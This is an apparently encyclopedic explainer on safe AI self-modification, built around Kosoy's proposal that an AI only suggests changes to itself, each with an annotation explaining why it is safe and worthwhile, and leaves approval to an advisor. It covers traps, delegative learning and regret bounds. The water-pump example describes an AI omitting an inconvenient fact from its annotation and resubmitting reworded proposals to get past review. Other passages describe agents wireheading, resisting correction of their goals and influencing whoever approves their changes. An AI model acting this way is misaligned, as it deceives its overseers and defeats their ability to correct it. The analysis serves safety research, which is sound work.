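# Safe self-modification by an AI that proposes changes, explains them and leaves approval to an advisor

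## The proposal: the AI suggests a change to itself and an advisor decides

An AI system modifies itself when it changes its own code, weights, beliefs, goals or learning procedure, or builds a successor that replaces it. People who work on AI safety worry that a bad change may be permanent, because the altered system is the one that would have to notice the error and reverse it. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher working on a mathematical theory of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), sketched a safeguard in which the AI would at first only suggest changes to itself. A trusted person or group, the advisor, would approve a change only if it came with an honest explanation, in ordinary language, of why it is safe and worth making.

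### What an AI can change, and why it may not change back

An AI that wrecks a file can usually restore it from a copy. Damage to its own judgement is harder to repair, because the AI will use that same judgement to decide whether anything needs restoring.

An AI whose goals change by accident may not choose to change them back. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an idealised agent will not choose to alter its utility function (the rule that scores outcomes as better or worse) if it weighs each possible change by its present one. This protects bad goals as well as good ones. If a bug in an unrelated update shifts the goals, the new version will judge a reversal by its new goals and score it as a loss. In other cases, the later version might be unable to go back because the change removed its access to its own code or the skill needed to repair it.

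The most obvious thing for an AI to change is its code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its source code at any time step, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. In a neural network, much of the behaviour depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so editing them also rewrites the program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) treats changing code and changing goals as two ways to change how an agent will act, and notes that an agent can bring about any change in its future behaviour by changing its future goals. A safeguard that covers code but not goals therefore provides very little protection.

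An AI may also propose changing how it learns. Liu and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argued that existing agents' self-improvement processes were often rigid and that agents need to be able to evaluate and adapt how they learn. Such a change affects everything the agent learns afterwards. Building a successor leaves the old system unchanged, but if the successor takes over its work, the practical result is the same as self-modification.

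In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), the agent at each step chooses an ordinary action in the world and names the rule of behaviour it will follow from the next step on. It leaves itself unchanged by naming its current rule again. This makes self-modification one of the agent's actions, so the theory of learning from actions applies to it.

### The terms the proposal borrows

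That theory is reinforcement learning: an agent acts in an environment that it does not fully know and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number attached to each situation the agent reaches. A policy is a rule that settles what the agent does, given what it has observed so far. A time discount, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $R(x_n)$ is the reward at step $n$, the total value of a history is

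$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n}R(x_n)$$

where the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1 as long as each reward does. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the agent plans further and further ahead.

A hypothesis is one of the environments the agent might be in, and a prior gives each hypothesis its starting probability. Regret is how much less value the agent gets than one that knew the true environment from the start. Learning well means keeping regret small whichever hypothesis is true.

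*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions and two possible environments. In the first environment, action *a* earns a reward of 1 every time, while action *b* sends the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does next. In the second, the actions are swapped. Because the agent has to act without knowing which environment it is in, no algorithm does well in both. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that chooses the wrong action on the first step loses 0.99 of a possible 1, whereas a mistake that wasted only one round would lose 0.01. The zero-reward state is a trap, which roughly means a state from which the agent can never again achieve the best long-run value.

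Kosoy's solution, delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), lets the agent hand any step to an advisor, who then picks the action. The agent learns from the advisor's choice and its result. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never steps into a trap and that, in every situation, the advisor has at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action. Her motivating cases are spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, where an agent cannot learn by making fatal mistakes.

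### What Kosoy proposed in 2018

The proposal is older than that paper and much less formal. It is a single paragraph near the end of a long essay on her learning-theoretic agenda, a programme for basing AI alignment on the mathematics of learning. She starts from the view that the dangers of self-modification are traps, "due to the irreversible nature of self-modification", and that DRL is therefore the right tool for them. She then describes how she expects this to work in practice.

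The AI would change itself "only by suggesting a self-modification and delegating its acceptance to the advisor". It can install the change or leave things as they are, but it does neither on its own authority. In ordinary delegation, such as steering a spacecraft for a moment, the advisor does what they would have done anyway, whereas an advisor who rules on a self-modification is answering a question that the AI has framed, about an option that may never have occurred to them. The assumption that the advisor avoids traps has to hold in that situation too.

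Approval then requires that the change come "annotated" with a natural-language explanation of "its safety and merit". If the annotation had to cover only safety, an AI could push through any number of pointless changes, each with some small leftover risk, and if it had to cover only merit, a fast and dangerous change would pass. Nothing in the wording obliges the advisor to approve a well-explained change.

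Kosoy expects the explanation to be "honest (non-manipulative)" because the AI samples it from the explanations the advisor might have produced unaided, rather than searching for the text most likely to win approval. "Non-manipulative" is narrower than the everyday sense of "honest". An advisor's own explanation can be sincere but wrong, and so can a sampled one.

Kosoy writes that the AI will "initially" not modify itself directly, which implies that it might do so later. Kosoy does not say what would end this initial period, who would decide that it was over, or whether that decision would itself count as a self-modification that needs approval.

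She presented the proposal as one of "only a few observations" on recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could improve itself in such a way that each gain speeds up the next. She wrote that this idea had "little rigorous support" so far, that it was far from clear the first human-level AI would work that way, and that the subject was not a high priority for her. Her essay is informal and proves no new theorems. Her other two observations have little to do with approval. In one, she treats self-modification as a game whose players are all the possible modified versions of the agent, with one version in control at a time. She suggests that the players might count as fully cooperative, because any modification that alters the utility function is a trap anyway. In the other, she treats self-improvement as an algorithm gradually learning the hardware it runs on, so that it can improve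 only up to the best possible implementation.

In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, an update published five years later, she wrote that she mostly stood behind the philosophy of the original, though her priorities had shifted slightly. The update still lists traps as an open problem. It covers self-improvement through "metacognitive agents", which can run programs internally, form beliefs about the results and arguably use what they learn to improve their own learning algorithm. It does not include the step in which an advisor approves an annotated change. She has not formalised the proposal or, as far as the update shows, withdrawn it.

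### An example: a faster planning routine

In a hypothetical example, an AI runs the pumps of a city's water system. Each day it picks one of four orders for the pumps, and it plans ten days ahead by scoring all $4^{10}$ (1,048,576) possible schedules. This is slow, so the AI works out a replacement method that builds schedules day by day and keeps only the fifty that have delivered the most water so far. The new method scores fewer than 1,500 schedules, including partial ones.

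The new routine also tends to discard schedules whose benefits come late. Taking a pump out of service for inspection on day two reduces the water supply at once but may prevent a burst pipe on day nine. A schedule that includes the inspection looks poor early on, so it tends to drop out of the best fifty long before day nine. The same flaw keeps the AI from reinstalling the old routine. Reinstalling it would cause a day of disruption and bring benefits over the following weeks, and the new routine discards plans like that. The AI therefore will not go back, even though its goals haven't changed.

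Under Kosoy's proposal the AI may not install the routine. It submits the new code together with an annotation, which might read:

> This change replaces the planner. The new planner scores about 1,500 schedules instead of about a million, so it can replan within seconds when demand shifts. On 10,000 past problems, it chose the same schedule as the old planner 9,940 times. In most of the other 60, it skipped an inspection that would have helped a week later. The change doesn't alter the goals or the logs, and the old planner stays on disk.

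The fourth sentence, on skipped inspections, is the one that matters to the city. An AI that wanted only approval could delete it, and a check for false statements would not catch the omission, because everything left, including the 99.4% agreement rate, would still be true.

The advisor can now accept or refuse. An advisor who knows something about pumps would probably notice the skipped inspections and refuse. The AI might then propose a narrower version that uses the fast planner for hourly adjustments and keeps the old one for anything involving maintenance. Kosoy's paragraph has no separate procedure for amendments, so the narrower version would be a new suggestion with its own annotation.

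After a refusal, the old planner keeps running and the city's planning stays slow. The AI also learns from the refusal, though less than it would from an acceptance. Suppose it initially considers the new planner equally likely to be safe or a trap, and the advisor accepts safe planners six times in ten and never accepts a trap. A refusal lowers the probability that the planner is safe from 50% to about 29%, while an acceptance raises it to 100%. That certainty depends entirely on the assumption that the advisor never accepts a trap. If the advisor accepts traps one time in ten, there is still a one-in-seven chance that an accepted planner is a trap.

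The AI can try again after the advisor refuses a proposal. Suppose the advisor mistakenly approves a bad proposal one time in twenty, and the AI submits twenty reworded versions, each of which the advisor judges independently. The chance that the advisor approves at least one is about 64%. Kosoy's paragraph includes no limit on resubmission. Any working version of her scheme would need one, or an advisor who remembers rejected proposals and recognizes them when reworded.

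### The four claims it needs

For the arrangement to be worth its trouble, four things have to be true.

1. **Self-modification is a trap.** If the city could run the new planner for a month, dislike the results and restore the old one at little cost, then monitoring and backups would do the job and approval in advance would mostly add delay.
2. **Delegation avoids traps at a bearable cost.** The advisor must not approve disasters, and the AI must not need the advisor so often that it becomes useless. Kosoy's 2019 theorem limits both regret and the number of delegations, for environments with finitely many states and an advisor who meets her two assumptions.
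3. **The annotation is honest.** It has to include the skipped inspections even when leaving them out would improve the odds of approval. Kosoy rests this on the way the AI produces the explanation, and does not ask the advisor to catch a misleading one.
4. **The advisor can judge the annotation.** A water engineer can see what a skipped inspection means. The same engineer might read an equally honest account of a change to the AI's weights and have no idea whether to say yes.

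## Theory: why an irreversible change to oneself counts as a trap

Kosoy's case for asking an advisor first depends on the concept of a "trap", which learning theory defines exactly. Some changes an AI could make to itself meet that definition, but many do not.

### A loss that never washes out

Kosoy works with environments that have finitely many states and actions. Let $V(s,\gamma)$ be the most value, on the scale from 0 to 1, that any policy can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. Let $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ be the most it can expect if it starts with action $a$. Then

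$$Q(s,a,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)R(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(t,\gamma)\big]$$

where $t$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that might come next. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the reward of any single round shrinks to nothing in the total. Both quantities settle on limits, $V^0(s)$ and $Q^0(s,a)$, which measure long-run value alone. An action avoids traps if $Q^0(s,a)=V^0(s)$, because the agent can then still expect the best long-run value it could have had. If $Q^0(s,a)<V^0(s)$, the action leads into a trap.

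Suppose a faulty planner leaves the city in the earlier example without water for thirty days, until engineers restore the old planner. With a daily discount factor of $\gamma=0.9999$, the city loses about 0.3% of the total value, and the loss tends to zero as $\gamma$ tends to 1. If nobody ever restores the old planner, the city loses nearly all of that value, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

An irreversible change is a trap only if it leaves the agent permanently worse off than the best it could have had. A permanent improvement may be just as hard to undo, but it isn't a trap because nothing is lost. A bad end that the agent cannot avoid isn't a trap either. If the universe runs down whatever anyone does, no action leaves the agent worse off than the best it could have had. The loss from a trap can also be small. If the city could have had 0.9 a day and the new planner delivers 0.85 forever,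 installing the planner was a trap.

Real agents plan with a fixed discount, which makes the distinction between a trap and a recoverable mistake less clear. A total failure that takes 1,000 rounds to repair loses 63% of the value at $\gamma=0.999$ but only 1% at $\gamma=0.99999$. For a fixed discount, Kosoy treats a trap as an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value, though somebody still has to decide what counts as substantial.

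### Two buttons

The earlier example of two actions and two environments allows a short proof. The actions are buttons, and the first press fixes the reward for every later round at 1 if the button is good and 0 if it is bad. The good button is A in environment X and B in environment Y.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's policy presses A. This number is the same in X and Y, because the agent has nothing to tell them apart. The later rounds together carry a weight of $\gamma$, so an agent that knew the environment would collect $\gamma$ from them. In X the uninformed agent expects $p\gamma$, and in Y it expects $(1-p)\gamma$. Its regret is therefore

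$$\text{Reg}_X=(1-p)\gamma,\qquad \text{Reg}_Y=p\gamma,\qquad \text{Reg}_X+\text{Reg}_Y=\gamma$$

Any policy's regrets in the two environments add up to $\gamma$, so at least one of them is $\gamma/2$ or more. This lower bound tends to 1/2 as $\gamma$ tends to 1, and it is exactly 1/2 if the count starts with the round after the press. Tossing a fair coin gives a regret of $\gamma/2$ in both environments, and no policy has a better worst case.

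More computing power would not change the result, because the proof holds however well the agent reasons. The agent needs knowledge from outside the problem, which the advisor in DRL supplies.

Kosoy has conceded that the definition has an awkward feature, which is that what counts as a trap depends on how the agent's uncertainty is divided into hypotheses, that is, on how much of it counts as ignorance and how much as chance in the world. Suppose a single environment replaces the two, and a fair coin decides after the press which button was the good one. The agent's prospects are as bad as before. But even an agent that knew everything about this environment could expect only $\gamma/2$, so pressing either button carries no regret and neither press is a trap.

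An AI with low regret can still be unsafe if its designers model the outcome of a rewrite as chance. Suppose the AI receives a reward of 0.4 per round, and a rewrite is equally likely to change that permanently to 1 or to 0. If the designers model the outcome as chance, the rewrite yields 0.5 per round on average, so installing it incurs no regret even though half the time it leaves the AI with a reward of 0 for good. If they instead model the two outcomes as two hypotheses about the rewrite, installing it is a trap under one of them. The second model is usually better for software, because the code either contains the flaw or doesn't before anyone installs it, and an inspection might find it.

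### Rewriting the agent as a move with no way back

If an AI can reach the computer it runs on, events in its environment can alter the program that chooses its actions. Standard reinforcement learning assumes this cannot happen. It treats the agent as separate from the environment, which can send it observations and rewards but cannot change its program.

Kosoy's solution is to treat the destruction or rewriting of the agent as a move into a state with no exit. The reward in that state is the expected value of the world continuing without the original agent. For example, if the pump controller gets a reward of 0.9 a day with its old planner and the city would get 0.95 under the new one, entering the state is an improvement. If the city would get only 0.7, the state is a trap that loses 0.2 a day forever. The action looks the same in both cases, and the evidence of which one is true arrives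 only after the version of the agent that could have used it is gone.

Unlike the agent with the buttons, the pump controller can decline the change. If the new planner is good, declining loses 0.05 a day, and the controller can still accept later if better evidence turns up. A wrong refusal therefore does little harm and can be corrected, unlike a wrong acceptance, which favours refusing when in doubt. This asymmetry disappears when an offer expires. For example, refusing a security patch that has to be installed before an attack can itself be a trap.

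An agent cannot learn about a trap by entering it, because it then has no chance to use the lesson. Many of the usual learning methods avoid this problem by assuming that the world returns to its starting point after each episode, or that it contains no fatal mistakes. Random exploration is harmful here because, as Kosoy points out, it eventually leads the agent into every trap it encounters. If an agent picks one of ten actions at random in 1% of rounds, and one of the ten is a trap, it has a 63% chance of falling into the trap within 1,000 rounds and a 99% chance within 5,000.

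An AI could also learn without first-hand experience by reasoning from the failures of other systems, just as people concluded that nuclear war was a bad idea without having to fight one. But reasoning without tests can make an agent far too cautious. Kosoy describes an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. It never lifts the arm, so it never finds out that nothing would have happened. An AI that reasoned this way about self-modification would never improve.

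### A game among versions

Modeling self-modification as entry into an inescapable state assumes that the change is irreversible. In practice, a modified AI usually goes on acting and might reverse the change. Kosoy's other model, a game whose players are all the possible versions of the agent, allows for that possibility.

The game's state includes both the condition of the world and the version in control, and some of that version's moves hand control to another version. Mathematicians call this a switching-controller stochastic game. In this model, a change is irreversible if no version that gains control will ever choose to undo it, even if it could. The switch to the fast planner in the water example is irreversible because the fast planner will never reinstall the old one, although it could.

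If the game is fully cooperative, as Kosoy suggests, guarantees about cooperative games would also apply to self-modification. She has not proved any such guarantees, and cooperation would not rule out cases like the fast planner, which shares the old planner's goals but still locks itself in. Her suggestion also treats every change of goals as a trap, which assumes that the original goals were right.

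### What a perfectly rational agent would do

An AI that foresaw the result of every change and judged it by its present goals might not need an advisor. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* examines this possibility by comparing agents that differ in how they value the future.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The replacement gives every future moment the highest possible score, so the agent makes the change and then has no reason to win at chess. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving the perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

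An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will choose all its future actions. It is therefore indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone. It does not seek out harmful changes, but it may make one by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and also recognises that the modified version will be choosing the actions. For this agent the paper proves that self-modification is harmless. Write $\pi_1$ for the original policy, $\pi_t$ for whatever policy has replaced it by time $t$, $h$ for the history so far, and $Q_1$ for value measured by the original utility function. If $\pi_1$ is optimal, then

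$$Q_1\big(h,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1\big(h,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

so the later version always chooses an action as good, by the original standard, as the one the original would have chosen. The proof goes step by step through time. Suppose the agent hands over to a version that acts worse than $\pi_1$ after some observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so handing over has a lower expected value than keeping $\pi_1$. An optimal agent would not have done it. An earlier proof by Bill Hibbard required the agent to leave itself alone unless a change brought a strict gain, whereas this one lets it break ties however it likes.

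The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent has to optimise perfectly and know which of its actions modify it and how. Its utility function and its beliefs about the world must depend only on what it does and observes, not on the modifications themselves. The guarantee covers only the histories the agent's own choices produce, so a later version may behave terribly in situations it should never reach.

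The paper lists difficulties that remain even when these assumptions hold. A realistic agent resists designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, the agent may modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, because exploration lowers utility in the short run. Each of these could be a trap from the designers' point of view, even though the agent would have good reasons of its own for entering it.

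*The Veto Variable* (2026) connects this result with later work on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that evaluates it. It concludes that an agent treats that process, including the people who specify and enforce its goals, as part of the environment to shape. An AI that doesn't change its own code may therefore still have a reason to influence whoever approves its changes.

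### Small errors that grow

Real systems do not optimise perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* asks what happens to the harmlessness theorem when an agent falls slightly short. Suppose that at the start its expected value is within $\epsilon$ of the best attainable. After $t$ steps in which it could modify itself, the expected shortfall from that point on can be as large as

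$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Discounting makes a loss of $\delta$ at time $t$ count for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. The agent's initial error allows it to lose up to $\epsilon$, measured from the start, so $\delta$ can reach $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The second term is the most that any agent can lose, because this paper does not rescale total value to 1.

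With $\gamma=0.99$, the most an agent can lose is 100. If the initial error is 0.1, a thousandth of that maximum, the possible loss grows to about 2 after 300 steps and to the full 100 after roughly 690. An agent that discounts the future has little reason to care what it will have become by then, so it can accept a change that is a trap in the long-run sense and treat it as negligible. This does no harm if its designers discount the future just as steeply, but often they will have added the discount only to make planning manageable.

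Unlike errors in optimisation, errors of knowledge do no extra harm when an agent can modify itself, provided it optimises perfectly. Such an agent may have a slightly wrong utility function, world model or discount rate, but it still acts well by them and makes no change to itself that looks bad by them. For example, if its utility function is off by at most 0.001 at each step, the loss at $\gamma=0.99$ is at most 0.2 out of 100, and it does not grow over time. If the agent also makes any error in optimisation, the loss again includes the exponential term.

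These are worst cases, and the paper shows that they are attainable by constructing agents that behave almost that badly. It does not claim that a typical agent would. The result also assumes that the agent has unlimited power to modify itself and that nobody can correct it, which is the situation an approving advisor is meant to prevent. The paper does not examine how much a fallible advisor would slow the decline.

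### Recent limits on learning and checking

Formal work from 2025 and 2026 has shifted its focus from what an agent wants to what the agent, or anyone checking it, can know about a change. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that the set of models an agent could reach through its changes must stay bounded relative to the data it has, even if the agent tests each change on fresh problems and keeps it only if its score improves.

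*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a self-modifying agent by its possible hypotheses, its learning algorithm, its memory, its reward interface and the layer that decides which edits to accept. It argues that if edits can expand the agent's capacity without limit, the agent may reach a point where a finite amount of correction no longer generalises. Suppose an advisor has corrected an AI on ten yes-or-no cases. If the AI can represent only a few rules, fitting all ten corrections narrows down how it will answer the eleventh case. If it has expanded until it can represent every pattern of answers, it can fit all ten and still answer the eleventh either way. People can still send corrections to such a system, but those corrections stop working on new cases, so the AI can enter a trap without any change to its goals.

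The theory of computation limits what can be checked before a change is installed. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every other program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves similar limits for pairs made up of an agent and a change to it. Such proofs use self-reference. A proposed successor might contain the checking program, run it on itself and do the opposite of what the verdict predicts. The paper avoids this problem by checking only a finite set of proposals and evaluating each for a bounded time. An engineer who tests a pump planner on a fixed list of past problems already works within such bounds. The theorem therefore doesn't make ordinary reviews useless, but it does rule out a reviewer who can settle every case.

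### How small risks add up

Rare traps still matter if an AI changes itself often. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of doing lasting harm, independently of the others. The chance of getting through 100 changes unharmed is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If a review stops nine in ten harmful changes, the risk per change falls to 0.1% and the chance of getting through 100 changes rises to about 90%. After 1,000 reviewed changes, it is back to about 37%. The review lets the AI make ten times as many changes for the same total risk. But if the quality of the review stays fixed, an AI that keeps accepting such changes will almost certainly suffer lasting harm eventually, even if each change looks worth its risk.

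The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate. The assumption that the risks are independent is also doubtful, and the true overall risk could be lower or higher than it implies. If all the risk comes from a hidden flaw that 1% of AIs have, the other 99% can make any number of changes without harm. But if one bad change makes the AI worse at assessing the next, later changes become riskier. Blind spots in the review also matter more than the average risk suggests. Suppose 97 of 100 changes each carry a 0.1% risk, and the other three, of a kind the reviewer does not understand, each carry a 20% risk. The chance of no harm is then about 46%, and those three changes account for nearly all of the danger.

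For an unending series of changes to stay reasonably safe, the risk per change must keep falling. If the $n$-th change carries a risk of $1\%/n^2$, the chance that harm never comes is about 98%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) shows that a gate which only classifies changes as safe or unsafe cannot keep letting useful changes through indefinitely if the permitted risk shrinks like $1/n^p$ with $p$ above 1. Under more lenient schedules, the benefit from the changes it approves still grows extremely slowly. With a verifier in place of the classifier, the benefit can grow in proportion to the number of changes. The theorems cover yes-or-no gates on changes to a system's parameters, so they do not settle how an advisor who reads explanations would fare, though an advisor who only develops a feel for which proposals look dangerous is worryingly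 similar to the classifier.

### Why not just undo it?

Programmers reverse bad changes every day. An AI could save a copy of itself, install the change on a second copy, test that copy on a set of problems and keep the change only if the results are good. Most bugs also make a system worse at its job without turning it against anyone. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had a bug that gave its bots a negative reward for reaching level 25, and it still played well. An AI that has become slightly worse should still be competent enough to notice and reverse the change.

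This objection is strong under the formal definition. If the AI reliably reverses a change within some fixed period, and the change has done no other lasting damage, the loss tends to zero as $\gamma$ tends to 1, so the change is not a trap. Kosoy's remark about "the irreversible nature of self-modification" is therefore too broad if it covers every change an AI might make. For example, an AI that reformats its own log files has modified itself, but it can reverse the change by restoring a backup.

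A saved copy may not make a change reversible, because the change can damage the AI's ability to notice the fault. Suppose an AI edits the routine that scores its test results and introduces an error that rates everything it does as excellent. Every test then comes back clean, so the AI sees no reason to restore the saved copy. An AI might even accept a doubtful change because it expects its later self to regret and reverse it, without realising that the change removes the regret.

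Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 to discover and revise its own rules of thumb, is the usual example. It could change itself in ways that stopped it working, and Lenat had to notice and restart it. The story supports the reply only in part. Such a change was a trap for the program alone, because it could not have recovered by itself. With Lenat watching, the change was only a nuisance, because he could restart the program.

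Trying a change on a copy helps most when the old version or a person judges the result, because an error in the new scoring routine then cannot distort the verdict. But the judge can assess only what the tests cover and what it can understand, and an AI makes many changes to handle problems that the old version could not. For example, the old pump planner planned only ten days ahead, so it would have missed a burst on day twelve.

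Restoring the old planner from a backup also doesn't repair damage to the city, such as a hospital flooded because a skipped inspection let a water main burst. Rollback is a real alternative to approval in advance when someone keeps the old version out of the AI's reach, judges the new one by standards that the change has not affected, and steps in before the damage spreads. Some self-rewriting programs already keep their old versions, but this doesn't ensure that anyone judges the new ones by unaffected standards.

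## Theory: what delegation to an advisor guarantees

In the two-button problem, no policy can keep its regret below about a half in both environments, because the agent has no evidence about which button is good. If the agent can watch an advisor who knows, it learns which button is good from a single press. Kosoy's 2019 theorem extends this result to any finite list of finite environments. The advisor may be slow and clumsy, as long as they never make a fatal mistake.

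### The agent, the advisor and the hypotheses

The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, one of which must be true, and assigns them equal probability. Each hypothesis consists of a Markov decision process (an environment in which the next state depends only on the present state and action) and the policy that the advisor follows there. The states, actions, starting state and rewards are the same in every hypothesis, so the agent knows what earns reward but has to learn how actions change the state and how the advisor behaves.

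Kosoy assumes that the advisor is $\epsilon$-sane, which means that under every hypothesis it never enters a trap and, in every state, takes the best long-term action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. The requirement about optimal actions is weak. An advisor who takes the best action one time in fifty and harmlessly wastes the other forty-nine rounds meets it with $\epsilon=0.01$. Where no action is dangerous, even an advisor who picks at random can qualify. An agent that always delegated would therefore stay out of traps but might collect very little reward.

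### The algorithm

Kosoy adapts posterior sampling, a standard method in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. Her version adds a check before every action. Its two settings are $T$, the number of rounds the agent keeps a drawn hypothesis, and $\eta$, the probability below which it discards a hypothesis.

1. Draw a hypothesis and keep it for $T$ rounds.
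2. In each round, find the action that is optimal under that hypothesis in the present state.
3. Compare the action with every hypothesis still on the list. If there is even one under which the advisor would never take it, delegate. Otherwise take it.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
5. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below $\eta$, and rescale the rest.

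If step 5 removes the drawn hypothesis before the $T$ rounds end, the agent takes any action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates if no such action exists.

In step 3, the agent uses the advisor's behaviour as evidence about danger. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action they might take is safe. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor in the same state before, because each hypothesis covers the advisor's behaviour in every state, and an observation in one state is therefore also evidence about what is safe in the others.

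In a variant of the two-button example, the agent can also wait. The advisor waits 90% of the time and presses the good button 10% of the time. The agent draws environment X, where A is good, so it plans to press A. But the advisor would never press A in environment Y, so the agent delegates. If the advisor waits, the agent learns nothing, because waiting is equally likely in both environments. The advisor's first press permanently rules out one environment. This takes ten delegations on average, and after thirty the agent still has about a 4% chance of not knowing which environment it is in.

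Step 5 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-trillion probability could force the agent to delegate an action repeatedly. But the agent may also discard the true hypothesis, and after that nothing prevents it from falling into traps.

### The bound

Averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, Kosoy proves that the regret is at most

$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\tau}{T}+\sqrt{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{\eta}\Big(|\mathcal A|+\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)\right)\quad\text{where}\quad \lambda=\frac{T\,(1-\gamma)\ln N}{\eta}$$

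Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $C$ is an unspecified constant that is the same for every problem. The symbol $\tau$ is the loss from recoverable mistakes, measured in rounds of reward and averaged over the hypotheses. If the worst such mistake loses the equivalent of thirty days' water, $\tau$ is on the order of 30.

The designers choose $\eta$ and $T$. Discarding hypotheses sooner reduces delegation but raises the risk of losing the true one. Kosoy lets $\eta$ shrink like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grow like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, which makes all four terms shrink at the same rate. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the regret under any single hypothesis is then at most

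$$C\left(N^{6}\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal A|\Big)(\tau+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

and the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, except in unlucky cases whose probability also tends to zero.

The horizon, roughly the number of rounds that matter to the agent, is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold, so the share of rounds that the agent delegates falls to about a thousandth. The designers have to choose the horizon in advance because $\eta$ and $T$ depend on it.

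The bound can be very loose. With two hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, and assuming $C=1$, it drops below 0.1 only at a horizon of about 11 million rounds, which is four months at one round per second. With a hundred hypotheses, the horizon is about $10^{18}$ rounds, or 35 billion years. The ten delegations in the button example suggest that an actual agent may learn far faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

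### Why the bound holds

As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, every action that passes step 3 is one the real advisor might take, so it cannot be a trap. The delegated actions are safe for the same reason. On average over the hypotheses, the agent discards the true hypothesis with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$, which gives the term $\eta N$.

The remaining loss comes from recoverable mistakes. Kosoy divides time into intervals of $T$ rounds. If the agent ends an interval in a worse state than it could have, but not in a trap, the loss is on the order of $\tau(1-\gamma)$. About $1/((1-\gamma)T)$ intervals have significant weight after discounting, so these losses total about $\tau/T$.

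Delegation is rare because the agent learns from it. When the agent delegates an action in step 3, the drawn hypothesis gives the advisor more than an $\epsilon$ chance of taking that action, while some other hypothesis gives no chance at all. Both have a probability of at least $\eta$, since the agent would otherwise have discarded them. The advisor's choice is therefore informative. Measured as entropy, the agent's uncertainty starts at $\ln N$, and each delegation removes on average at least

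$$\eta\,\ln\!\left(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon-1}\right)$$

With ten hypotheses, $\eta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the agent delegates at most about 6,000 times in expectation, however long it runs, provided the true hypothesis stays on the list. The last term of the bound comes from counting a loss of up to a whole interval's reward for each delegation, then multiplying by $1/\eta$ because the agent may seldom draw the true hypothesis.

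The agent can also lose reward by acting on a wrong hypothesis, but these losses are informative too. A wrong choice of hypothesis loses reward only if the rewards the agent expects to see depend on which hypothesis is true, and in that case seeing them reduces its uncertainty. The square-root term limits how much the agent can lose in this way before it has eliminated its $\ln N$ of uncertainty.

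### How careful the advisor has to be

The 2019 theorem requires an advisor who never enters a trap. Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) allows fatal mistakes and works out how rare they must be. In that setting only the advisor knows the reward, so the agent has to learn the goal as well as the dangers. The advisor's chance of taking an action $a$ falls exponentially with $\ell(a)$, the share of the total value that the action loses:

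$$\Pr(a)\le e^{-\beta\,\ell(a)}\Pr(a^{*})$$

where $a^{*}$ is the advisor's most likely action and $\beta$ measures how rational the advisor is. The discount factor is $\gamma=e^{-1/t}$, which makes $t$ the horizon. The agent learns to do nearly as well as possible if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$.

In the discussion under the post, Kosoy gave an example with three actions. Action 0 is a trap, after which the reward is 0 forever. Action 1 earns nothing this round and changes nothing. Action 2 earns 1. Taking the trap loses almost all of the value, while taking action 1 loses only one round's reward out of about $t$ rounds.

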